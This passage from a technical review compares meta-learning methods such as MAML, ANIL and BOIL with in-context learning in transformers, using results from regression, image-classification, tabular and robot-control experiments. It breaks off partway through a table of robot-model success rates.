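More than half of the gain here comes from learning that "now" is as common as "later". Demonstrations with random labels can also provide this kind of correction, so improvement from a prompt does not by itself show that the model has learned the rule.

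The identity requires that the query affect what the model stores only through the examples, and it averages over the true distribution of examples and queries. If prompting and fine-tuning start from the same model, both have the same correction of the prior, so the comparison depends on storage and decoding.

When the examples fit in the context window, a transformer's activations retain all the information in them, so fine-tuning can outperform prompting only by decoding that information better, and its advantage can't exceed the prompt's decoding loss. Chlon and Huang tested this on a small transformer trained to do regression in context. Prompting did better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per block of 16 query examples, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse. But with GPT-2 and text passages, fine-tuning did better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so GPT-2 must have lost at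 least that much in decoding its prompt.

When the examples don't all fit in the context window, a prompt's gain is limited to the information in those that do, plus the correction of the prior. In the regression test, fine-tuning overtook prompting with a window of 8 examples once it had 128 to train on, and with a window of 16 once it had 256. Fine-tuning's gain rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 bits with 1,024, close to the limit of 11.5 bits for any method.

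**Updates with little storage.** An update that can store only a few bits must do worse than the prompt if the prompt's gain exceeds the update's capacity plus the correction of the prior. In the same test, this means the 2-bit and 4-bit updates cannot match the prompt. The limit rarely matters for full fine-tuning, because a million weights at 16 bits each can hold 16 million bits.

The identity holds for any model, so it can't predict which side will win without measurements. In the regression test, where the information terms were known exactly, Chlon and Huang used them with one side's measured gain to settle 25 of 64 comparisons, all correctly. Nobody knows these terms for ordinary text, so Chlon and Huang use a statistical test on new queries instead. MAML and a prompted language model start from different models, so the corrections of their priors no longer cancel, and the fair comparison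 is the total number of bits each needs for the query.

### Beside the guarantees for weight updates

The guarantees for prompts and for weight updates depend on much the same condition, task diversity, and give a similar reduction in the number of examples needed, from about d to about k.

The learners differ in what they can do when the condition fails. If a new task depends on a feature that no training task used, Magen and Vardi's matrix W filters out most of that feature, and no prompt can change W. MAML's gradient steps, however, can at least change every weight. The failures with shifted inputs also show that the learning procedure a transformer acquires may work only on data like its training data.

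Neither set of assumptions closely describes a real language model. The theorems about weight updates mostly assume linear features and training that finds the best fit. Those about prompts often assume linear attention, a single layer and random regression problems, as Tong and colleagues point out. The Bayesian analyses of Xie and colleagues and of Lin and Lee assume a perfectly trained model. They allow more realistic tasks, but their results depend on how probable each task was in pretraining. Nobody can list the tasks in a web-scale collection of text, so we don't know whether the office's rule has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. If each label provides one bit of information, the model would need about 10 demonstrations in the first case and 40 in the second.

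## Experiments with small models trained from scratch

Researchers who train a small model from scratch can generate all of its training tasks themselves, so they know whether a test task is new and how it differs from the training tasks. If the tasks are simple enough, they can also calculate what the best possible learner would predict. And because small models take little compute to train, they can train dozens that differ in only one respect, such as the number of training tasks. The drawback is that the tasks are artificial, mostly random functions and scrambled pictures.

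### MAML and black-box learners on unfamiliar tasks

Finn and Levine proved that MAML is as expressive as a black-box meta-learner, then tested whether the two behave differently in practice. They compared MAML with SNAIL, which processes the support set through layers of convolution and attention, and with MetaNet, in which one network produces weights for another. They used two kinds of task, 5-way 1-shot Omniglot and predicting a sine wave from five of its points. The training waves had amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and phases from 0 to π.

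All three methods did about equally well on new tasks from the training range. Finn and Levine then tested them on waves with amplitudes from 5 to 10, waves with phases from π to 2π (the training waves turned upside down), and sheared or rescaled characters. MAML did better than the other two methods on these unfamiliar tasks.

A likely reason is that gradient descent reduces the error on the support set whether or not the task is familiar, and can continue for as long as that helps. The MAML model was trained with five inner steps but kept improving with more, especially on waves outside the training range. In 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, it took 100 steps on the 20 drawings without losing accuracy on other drawings. A network that started from random weights also fitted the 20 drawings perfectly, but did very badly on others.

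MAML's starting weights also contributed to its advantage. Finn and Levine trained another network on the same waves, with a description of each wave as an extra input, then fine-tuned it on waves outside the range. This network easily overfitted the five points, so gradient descent alone does not explain the difference.

SNAIL and MetaNet were strong systems in 2017, but neither was a modern transformer, and their training tasks covered a narrow range. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) changed both conditions and got the opposite result. They made thousands of tasks from the MNIST digits by multiplying the pixels by a random matrix, which destroys the image's layout, and shuffling the ten labels, with a new matrix and shuffle for each task. After training on these tasks, each learner received 99 labelled examples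 from a dataset and classified the 100th. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Learner | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no meta-training | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
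| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |

The transformer beat MAML on every dataset, including three it was not trained on. So MAML does not always do better on unfamiliar tasks, and a black-box learner can acquire a broadly useful procedure if its training tasks are varied enough.

The table is weaker evidence that transformers are better than MAML. MAML did worse than gradient descent without meta-training on three of the four datasets, which suggests that this version was much weaker than MAML can be. It updated its weights after each example, whereas MAML normally takes several steps on the whole support set. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML works mainly by reusing features, and there is little to reuse when every task scrambles the pixels differently. Each figure is also based on only 768 predictions, so gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

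### Which functions a transformer can learn from a prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested how well a transformer could learn a class of functions when trained only on that class. They trained a separate 12-layer model, with 9.5 million weights, for each of several classes. Every training prompt used a newly drawn function, each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and each model trained on 32 million functions in all. The test functions were new draws from the same class.

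The errors below are on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1.

| Function class | Examples in the prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 0.02 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear, only 3 inputs matter | 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 (Lasso) |
| Linear, only 3 inputs matter | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees with 4 levels | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
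| Networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (gradient descent) |

The transformer came close to least squares, which is the best possible method for the first class. The 12-layer transformer reached an error of 0.01 on this problem with between 20 and 40 examples, whereas one linear attention layer needs about 2,100. The transformer also nearly matched Lasso, a version of least squares that favours solutions with few non-zero weights. It did so in a single forward pass, while Lasso takes many rounds of optimisation.

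The transformer cannot have done this by recalling training functions. Even the closest of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would give an error of about 0.2 on a new linear function. When Garg and colleagues limited training to 10,000 linear functions, the closest would have given an error of about 0.5, but the model's error was almost as low as before.

The decision trees gave the most striking result, though the comparison is uneven. Each tree makes four checks, each on whether a particular input is positive, and then outputs one of 16 values. XGBoost, which builds many trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, had only the 100 examples, or about six for each output value. The transformer had also trained on millions of such trees, so it could learn that they always had four levels and split at zero. When XGBoost received only the signs of the inputs, it no longer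 had to find where to split, and its error fell from 0.62 to 0.31. The transformer's error was still much lower, so it had learned more about the trees than where they split.

For the last class, the standard method was to train a network of the same form on the 100 examples. The transformer that had learned this class could also learn linear functions, which it had not been trained on specifically. Its error on them was 0.34 with 20 examples and 0.01 with 100, similar to the 0.37 and 0.003 of a network trained by gradient descent. Least squares finds the linear function exactly from only 20 examples, so the transformer's more general procedure needed more examples than least squares to learn simple functions.

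The model's error on unfamiliar prompts depended on how they differed from the training prompts. With 40 examples, tripling the weights of a linear function raised the error from 0.0006 to 0.03, and tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. The error was only 0.004 when the examples and the query came from different regions of the input space. Nearest-neighbour methods do badly in that test, so the model was not simply copying the answer of a similar example.

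### How many training tasks it takes

A model trained on a few dozen functions could memorise them all and use the prompt only to identify the right one, but a model trained on millions practically has to learn how to learn. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the point at which a transformer switches from task recognition to task learning. Their tasks were linear functions of eight inputs with noisy answers, and a prompt held up to 16 examples. They fixed the number of training tasks, M, but drew new inputs and noise for every prompt.

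They compared the transformer with two ideal learners. The first is given the M training tasks and assumes that the prompt comes from one of them. The second assumes that any linear function is possible and uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. If inputs were single numbers and the training tasks had weights 1 and 3, the two learners would give different estimates for a new task with weight 5. As the number of examples grew, the first would settle on 3, while the second would approach 5.

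With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first learner and did poorly on new tasks. As M grew, it moved towards ridge regression and, with enough tasks, nearly matched it. Raventós and colleagues also varied the amount of training without adding tasks. When M was between 1,024 and 16,384, more training made the model rely more on its training tasks. From 32,768 tasks upwards, more training brought it closer to ridge regression. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and quadrupling the batch size or doubling the training steps did not move it.

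Above the threshold, the transformer succeeded on new tasks but did not fully minimise its training error. The first ideal learner has the lowest possible training error, because the training prompts come only from the M tasks. A transformer that reached this minimum would make the same predictions as that learner and fail on new tasks.

The threshold is far higher than the theorems about shared representations might suggest. A few dozen random tasks cover all eight directions of the input space, which is the kind of diversity those theorems require. But the theorems assume the learner already has a regression procedure, and address only whether it can find the right features. The transformer also has to learn the procedure, and apparently does so reliably only when that is easier than memorising the tasks.

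The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 inputs to 65,000 with 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover all possible linear functions, which grows exponentially. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, probably because it could memorise less. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly during training, also lowered the threshold but made the model less accurate.

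Kirsch and colleagues found a similar sequence with their scrambled digits. Models trained on few tasks memorised them and gained nothing from the examples in the prompt. With more training tasks, the models used the examples to identify a known task, so the examples helped only on tasks they had seen. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, the examples also helped on new tasks, including ones with pictures of clothing instead of digits. Because such different kinds of task gave similar results, the switch is more likely to be a general feature of transformers, although the exact threshold depends on the setting.

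More tasks also made training harder. In one of their runs, the error barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. These plateaus were longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches. They disappeared when some of the training examples in each batch kept the same label order, which gave the model something easy to memorise first. Similarly, when Garg and colleagues trained a model on linear functions of 50 inputs, it made almost no progress in 500,000 steps unless training began with simpler functions and shorter prompts.

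### Training data that favour learning from context

In these experiments, every training prompt was a small learning problem. Ordinary text is not organised that way, so Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested which statistical properties of text might still lead a model to learn from context (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot characters followed by a ninth to classify. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. Yin and colleagues had found that permanent labels almost completely stopped MAML from learning new characters.

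In one test, the context contained four drawings each of two new characters, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned to the characters, so a model could beat 50% accuracy only by learning from the context. In the other test, the model had to label a familiar character that did not appear in the context, which it could do only if it had stored the label in its weights.

The most important properties were:

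- **Burstiness.** Words in a text tend to come in clusters. In a bursty training sequence, the character to classify had already appeared three times in the context, and so had one other character. The more of these sequences the training data contained, the better the model learned from context.
- **Many rare classes.** Learning from context improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which Chan and colleagues reached by rotating and flipping the drawings. Both burstiness and a large number of classes were necessary.
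- **Changing meanings.** The model also relied more on context when a character could have different labels in different sequences, or when drawings of the same character varied more.

Each of these changes made memorised labels less useful or harder to acquire, and the model became worse at the second test as it became better at the first. Large language models can both learn from context and recall what they have memorised, so Chan and colleagues looked for data that would produce both abilities. They succeeded by making some characters much more common than others, with frequency proportional to 1/rank, which is roughly the pattern of words in natural languages. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common account for about 29% of appearances. The model memorised those ten and learned the rest from context. It lost the ability to learn from context when the distribution was steeper, and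 memorised nothing when all characters were equally common.

Recurrent networks with the same depth and number of weights as the transformers never did better than chance on new characters in any of the settings Chan and colleagues tried. Two decades earlier, though, Younger and colleagues had trained a recurrent network to learn functions from examples. Recurrent networks can evidently learn from context when the training task requires it, but are much less likely to learn this way when memorising would also work. Kirsch and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their tests, how well an architecture learned depended more on the size of its working memory than on its number of weights. A transformer's memory grows with every example in the prompt, while a recurrent network must fit them all into a state of fixed size.

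### Losing the ability with further training

A model's ability to learn from context can weaken as training continues. In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, the ability appeared early and then declined as the model memorised more labels. Singh and colleagues studied this effect in *The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2023), and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites several later studies of how it arises.

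Raventós and colleagues measured the same kind of reversal in linear regression. When the number of training tasks, M, was below the threshold, a small transformer's predictions first approached those of ridge regression, then moved away from them as the model learned the individual tasks. For M up to 1,024, the reversal began at a training step roughly proportional to M^0.47, so sixteen times as many tasks made it begin about 3.7 times later. Above the threshold they saw no reversal, even in runs four times as long.

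This may explain why 10,000 functions were enough for Garg and colleagues. However, they used more inputs per function, and Raventós and colleagues found that more inputs raise the threshold. A model below the threshold can still do well on new tasks if training stops early enough.

### Efficiency compared with the best possible learner

Garg and colleagues showed that a transformer's error falls about as fast as that of good standard methods. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, asked how many more examples a transformer needs than the best possible learner to reach the same error. Their tasks were random curves, each a sum of sine and cosine waves with up to ten frequencies. The prompts did not include the number of frequencies, so the best possible learner weights all ten options by their probability given the examples. Joo and Klabjan trained the transformers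 on prompts with 50 examples and tested them with up to 100.

The transformer needed at most about 10% more examples than the best method on easy targets, which took it 19 examples or fewer on average, and about 45% more on the hardest targets. On easy targets, it also beat or equalled all the standard statistical methods it was compared with that choose a single number of frequencies. But on hard targets, it failed in about a fifth of cases even with three times as many examples as the best of these methods.

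A small constant error is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the best method's error is 1/t after t examples, and the transformer's is 1/t + 0.005:

| Target error | Examples for the best method | Examples for the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 |

The transformer never reaches an error of 0.005, however long the prompt. The constant error that remains corresponds to the Bayes gap in Wakayama and Suzuki's analysis, which adding demonstrations does not necessarily reduce. In the experiments, the distance between the transformer's predictions and the best ones stopped shrinking after the first few examples. This inefficiency began at prompt lengths seen in training, which went up to 50 examples, so unfamiliar prompt lengths cannot be the only cause.

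Joo and Klabjan call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning and prove that it grows as targets become harder. However, the proof assumes that the extra error stays above some fixed minimum and does not establish that this is true of every transformer. In their tests, larger models and longer training prompts lowered the minimum but did not eliminate it. This minimum error makes little difference when there are only a few examples.

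### One pass or several

The examples might also be used better if the model went over them in several rounds, as gradient descent does. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, tested this with a transformer that reads a query, its own previous prediction and a batch of up to 100 examples, then outputs a better prediction. It can repeat this with new batches. With one pass, the method is ordinary in-context learning. The tasks were again scrambled versions of image datasets, and the figures are error rates:

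| Training images | Test images | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 24.9% | 12.4% | 9.7% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 31.9% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 29.1% | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 59.4% | 54.2% |

Repeated passes helped on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. But each pass uses another batch, so ten passes may use ten times as many examples as one. The results show that a model can keep learning from more examples than fit in its prompt, but not that it learns more from the same few examples. More passes did not always help. When the task was to infer the causal order of 20 variables with unfamiliar nonlinear relationships, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after five passes and rose to 0.61 after ten.

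In a second version, the transformer repeatedly revised the weights of a simple linear classifier, which then made the predictions. This is closer to MAML, but the update rule is learned instead of fixed. Mittal and colleagues gave the transformer the examples, the gradients of the classifier's error, or both. When the transformer was trained on MNIST and made ten updates on Fashion-MNIST, the classifier's error was 43.5% with gradients alone, 35.3% with examples alone and 32.0% with both. A gradient summarises a batch of examples and loses some of the information in it. But on CIFAR-10, after training on ImageNet, gradients alone did best, with an error of 14.7% compared with 28.8% for examples alone. Mittal and colleagues suggest that gradients are more reliable when the classifier has many weights.

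The comparison did not include MAML, so it remains unclear how much a learned update rule gains over a fixed one. The training method rewards each update for its immediate improvement and avoids MAML's most compute-intensive step, which is differentiating back through earlier updates. Test-time training applies a related idea to large models by updating their weights on the examples supplied with a request.

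### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that transformers can learn new tasks from a prompt, but Garg and colleagues leave open how far large language models do so. Most of the small models were trained directly on the in-context objective, and Shen and colleagues warn against equating this with training on web text. Chan and colleagues came closer to ordinary text by letting the model memorise, but their data were still short sequences of pictures and labels.

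The thresholds are especially hard to apply to language models. They changed with the size of the model and the number of inputs, and whether a model below the threshold could handle new tasks depended on how long it had trained. In language, it isn't clear what counts as one task. Sorting mail for two firms might be two tasks or two examples of the same one. Raventós and colleagues suggest that, because the threshold in their experiments was moderate, language models may learn many tasks quite unlike their training text. This hypothesis is reasonable, but regression experiments cannot test it.

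Small models also lack the knowledge that makes many language tasks easy. Training on random linear functions can teach a model only how those functions are distributed and how to fit them. The office's rule, by contrast, depends on knowing that an auditor and a client are outside the firm and that the person who waters the plants is probably part of it. A language model may therefore need fewer examples than regression experiments suggest, or it may settle on a familiar rule that the staff do not use.

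## Benchmarks on images, tables and robot control

Few-shot benchmarks built from real pictures, tables and robot tasks let a method use more prior knowledge than random functions do, but it is harder to tell how new their test tasks are. For several years the main ones were Omniglot and MiniImagenet. Omniglot has 20 drawings of each character, all by different people. Finn and colleagues trained on 1,200 of its characters, added copies rotated by quarter turns, and tested on the remaining characters. MiniImagenet has 100 classes of 600 colour photographs each. Researchers usually train on 64 classes, tune their settings on 16 and test on the other 20.

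In 2017, MAML had the best scores on both benchmarks, though its lead on Omniglot was narrow. The table compares it with fine-tuning and with matching networks, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced.

| Method | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | not reported | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| Matching networks | 93.8% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
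| MAML | 95.8% | 48.7% | 63.1% |

Finn and colleagues also tested MAML without convolutional layers, to match the memory network of Santoro and colleagues. Given one drawing of each of five new characters, MAML classified 89.7% of further drawings correctly, compared with 82.8% for the memory network. The two tests may have used different characters, because Santoro and colleagues' division of characters into training and test sets was not available.

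These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Systems with large pretrained image networks exceed 95% on the 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet test.

### What the inner loop changes

MAML's inner loop might quickly rebuild the network's features for each new task, or the starting weights might already contain features that suit the task. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested which of these happens. The last layer has to change in either case, because its first output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next, so the question is about the layers below it.

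"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" trained MAML in the usual way, then stopped the inner loop from updating some of the layers at test time. With all four convolutional layers frozen, accuracy on MiniImagenet fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. When each layer's activations were compared before and after adaptation, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. This difference between the layers was already present after 10,000 training rounds.

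ANIL ("almost no inner loop") is a variant of MAML whose inner loop updates only the last layer, during both training and testing. The outer loop still trains every layer.

| Test | MAML | ANIL |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot | 63.1% | 61.5% |

ANIL was 1.7 times as fast as MAML per training round and 4.1 times as fast at test time. After training, Raghu and colleagues could discard the last layer and classify a picture by comparing its features with those of the support set. Task-by-task training still mattered. Features from multitask training, which has no task-specific step, did worse than random features.

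Freezing the features seems to hurt performance when there are more examples, since scores fell by about two points in both 5-shot comparisons. The test classes also came from the same collection of photographs as the training classes, so features that suited one group probably suited the other. The results therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

### Adapting features to unfamiliar images

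BOIL, a method by Oh and colleagues, reverses ANIL by freezing the last layer in the inner loop and updating everything below it. Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) compared BOIL and ANIL with MAML and with their own method, Meta-ticket, which leaves the network's starting weights random and uses the outer loop to choose which connections to keep. The inner loop then trains the remaining weights by gradient descent.

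Each method was trained on MiniImagenet and tested on new MiniImagenet classes, on CUB (photographs of 200 bird species) and on photographs of cars. All tests were 5-way 5-shot, and the network was a 12-layer ResNet.

| Method | MiniImagenet | CUB | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | 66.9% | 53.9% | 40.9% |
| MAML | 67.5% | 54.4% | 43.7% |
| BOIL | 69.7% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| Meta-ticket | 71.3% | 58.0% | 45.9% |
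| Meta-ticket with BOIL | 74.2% | 64.1% | 55.2% |

BOIL's lead over MAML is 2.2 points on familiar images and 4.4 points on birds, which suggests that adapting the features helps more when the images are unfamiliar. Meta-ticket's results are less clear, because its lead is about as large on MiniImagenet as on birds. With a much larger network, however, its lead was 11.8 points on MiniImagenet and 16.8 on birds. MAML did worse with the larger network than with the smaller one on all three datasets.

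Chijiwa and colleagues offer a rough explanation of why MAML's features barely change in the inner loop. When training has converged, the slope of the outer objective is near zero. If the inner steps are small, that slope is almost the same as the slope the inner loop follows, so the inner loop changes little. But this holds only if the slope is near zero for each task separately, and convergence only requires the slopes to cancel on average. In the earlier example with two tasks and a single weight, MAML converges to 0.2, where the inner slopes are 0.2 and −3.2. The argument may describe what happened in their networks, where they measured shrinking inner gradients, but it doesn't prove that MAML must behave this way.

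### Plain pretraining as a rival

If MAML mostly reuses features, ordinary training might supply equally good ones. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training an ordinary classifier on all the training classes, then fitting a new last layer to each support set. On 5-way 5-shot MiniImagenet, this baseline scored 62.5% and MAML 62.7%, whereas fine-tuning had trailed MAML by 13 points in the 2017 comparison. With one example per class, the gap was 4.4 points, compared with 20 in 2017. Part of the change from 2017 came from *data augmentation*, which adds cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the training pictures. Without it, the baseline's 5-shot score fell to 54.5%.

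MAML beat the baseline 75.8% to 64.2% when both were trained and tested on birds with a small network. The gaps between methods shrank with deeper networks. With a deeper network trained on MiniImagenet and tested on birds, the baseline scored 65.6% and MAML only 51.3%. The baseline had taken 100 gradient steps on each support set and MAML only a few. MAML improved considerably when it also took 100.

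In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (2020), Tian and colleagues found that fitting a new last layer to fixed pretrained features beat many meta-learning methods, including MAML, on the standard benchmarks.

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* that earlier comparisons of pretraining and meta-learning had used different networks and training procedures. They compared MAML with plain pretraining on 21 benchmarks, using the same network and optimiser for both and training each model until it stopped improving. They also measured how diverse each benchmark's tasks were by recording which weights of a fixed network mattered most for each task, then averaging the distance between these records over pairs of tasks.

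On average, pretraining did better when diversity was low and MAML did better when it was high. Both differences were small, about 0.1 standard deviations of the accuracy across test tasks, or somewhat under two percentage points. These averages exclude comparisons in which the methods were within about a point of each other.

The averages hide much larger differences between datasets. Within the low-diversity group alone, results ranged from 1.3 standard deviations in favour of pretraining, on photographs of textures, to 1.0 in favour of MAML, on birds. Diversity doesn't explain that range well, since the three least diverse benchmarks all favoured MAML, the opposite of the overall pattern. Miranda and colleagues show that neither method always wins, but diversity can't be the only thing that decides the winner. They also tested only one meta-learning algorithm, MAML, which *Exploring the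 Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) calls the simplest.

Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, investigated why fine-tuning can outperform MAML on unfamiliar data. They hypothesised that MAML specialises in learning from very few examples of familiar data. In support of this, MAML's 1-shot accuracy fell when its training tasks had more examples per class. MAML also did worse when they replaced its trained last layer with a random one, even after many inner steps.

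To measure how broad each method's features were, they froze the network and trained a new last layer to tell all the test classes apart, with many examples. The features from ordinary pretraining did best in every setting, and MAML's got worse as the network got deeper. This fits the hypothesis that ordinary training learns many kinds of feature, some of which remain useful elsewhere. Among the three methods tested, though, those with broader features were not reliably more accurate on few-shot tasks. Huisman (2024), in *Understanding deep meta-learning*, therefore writes only that MAML "may fail to generalize" because its features lack diversity.

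### Image classifiers that learn in context

Fifty, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*, trained a transformer called CAML to learn new image classes without any weight updates. It works as follows:

1. A frozen image network turns each picture into a vector. Fifty and colleagues used CLIP, which had learned to match pictures from the web with their captions.
2. The program attaches a code for the class to the vector of each support picture, and a code meaning "unknown" to the query picture.
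3. The transformer processes all the vectors together and outputs the query's class. Unlike a language model, it lets every example use information from every other, so their order makes no difference.

CAML can change how it compares pictures from one task to the next. For example, Fifty and colleagues gave it support pictures that differed in both subject and artistic medium. When the query was an embroidery, its CLIP vector was closest to that of an oil painting, but CAML matched it with the embroidery in the support set.

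CAML was trained on few-shot tasks from four large datasets and tested on 11 benchmarks without further training. On eight of them, it matched or beat P>M>F, a leading method that trains on each benchmark's own training classes. It was well behind P>M>F on low-resolution photographs, aircraft and chest X-rays. On 5-way 5-shot chest X-rays, it scored 22.2%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, while P>M>F scored 32.1%.

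The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method. P>M>F used a different image network, and CAML's 1-shot accuracy on aircraft rose from 63.3% to 81.8% when Fifty and colleagues gave it a larger one. But MiniImagenet's classes all come from ImageNet, one of CAML's four training datasets, so the "new" classes in that test were probably not new to CAML.

The CAML results include no MAML score. The closest comparison on the same splits is with MetaOpt, a bi-level method whose inner loop fits a linear classifier to the support pictures' features. Both methods used the same frozen CLIP network. With one example per class, CAML scored higher on nine of the 11 benchmarks and led by an average of 5.6 points across all 11. With five examples per class, it scored higher on only six, and its average lead was 0.5 points. CAML's training seems to help most when there is too little data to fit a classifier.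 However, freezing CLIP leaves MetaOpt's outer loop little to adjust, so this is close to a comparison with plain pretraining.

Updating CLIP during meta-training did not generally improve the methods that did so. ProtoNet, which assigns a picture to the class with the nearest average features, improved from 85.3% to 92.1% on 1-shot MiniImagenet but fell from 62.4% to 37.9% on aircraft. Its training had apparently damaged features needed to classify the specialised images.

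The choice of training tasks also matters. Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, trained a similar transformer on Meta-Album, a collection of 30 small datasets from ten subject areas, such as plants, vehicles and satellite images. Each training task used pictures from a single dataset. They compared three sizes of the collection with training on ImageNet, a single dataset of 1.28 million pictures. The tests were 5-way 5-shot:

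| Training data | CUB (birds) | EuroSat (satellite images) | CIFAR-FS (everyday objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Album, few classes | 62.2% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| Meta-Album, many classes | 88.9% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| Meta-Album, many classes and more pictures of each | 90.4% | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet | 79.6% | 56.7% | 85.3% |

Adding classes helped far more than adding pictures of the same classes, much as Chan and colleagues found with Omniglot characters. But adding classes also added pictures, because each new class came with its own. The test datasets were not part of Meta-Album, but birds and satellite images both fall within its subject areas. The table is therefore better evidence that many small datasets can replace one large one than that the model can handle entirely new kinds of image.

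Scores for one benchmark, 5-way 5-shot CUB, show how much depends on the pretrained image network. The exact test classes may differ between papers.

| Method | Image network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | Trained on MiniImagenet | 51.3% |
| Pretraining and a new last layer | Trained on MiniImagenet | 65.6% |
| Transformer trained on Meta-Album | Pretrained on ImageNet | 90.4% |
| CAML | CLIP | 97.1% |
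| ProtoNet | CLIP, frozen | 97.1% |
| MetaOpt | CLIP, frozen | 97.2% |

Among the methods that use CLIP, the choice of learning procedure makes almost no difference on this test, so in-context learning does not account for the whole improvement from MAML's 51.3% to CAML's 97.1%.

### Tables

Predicting from a table, such as which customers will cancel a contract, has usually meant fitting and tuning a boosted tree model like XGBoost separately for each table. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a transformer that takes the labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of new rows in a forward pass.

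The model is trained to minimise the in-context objective on millions of synthetic tables. A program makes each table by drawing a random network of causes and effects, passing random numbers through it, and picking some of the resulting columns as inputs and another as the answer. In effect, the designers choose the task distribution. A perfectly trained model would make the Bayesian prediction for that distribution, so its accuracy on real tables depends on how closely the synthetic ones resemble them.

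*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) introduced the second version of TabPFN, designed for up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On classification tables within those limits, it did better in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, raised the intended limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and its developers report that it clearly outperforms tuned tree models on TabArena, a public benchmark. These results show that in-context learning can also be competitive when a task has thousands of examples.

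### Control tasks

In reinforcement learning, a task's support set consists of trial runs and their rewards. Finn and colleagues trained MAML to control a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant", and each task was to run in a given direction or at a given speed. Most gradient steps used 20 runs, and each further step needed new runs because the updated controller behaves differently. MAML performed well after two or three steps, about 40 to 60 runs. Pretraining on all the tasks together was sometimes worse than starting from random weights, perhaps because rewarding the same controller for running both forwards and backwards prevents it from learning either.

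Raghu and colleagues repeated some of these tests with ANIL. It matched MAML at moving a point to a goal and at running at a set speed. On the cheetah's direction task, its average reward was 363, more than twice MAML's 170. Adapting only the last layer to each task was therefore enough here too, although only the goal changed between tasks, not the body or the physics.

Current robot models start from much broader pretraining. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations from the place where it will work, without a bi-level outer loop. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) measured how many demonstrations six such models, two from the π family and four from the GR00T family, needed in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with a robot arm. The table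 gives success rates for five of them on a suite of ten short tasks that differ in the layout of objects. Demonstration counts are for the whole suite, so 50 means about five per task.

| Model | 25 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | All 432 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75% | 94% | 97–99% |
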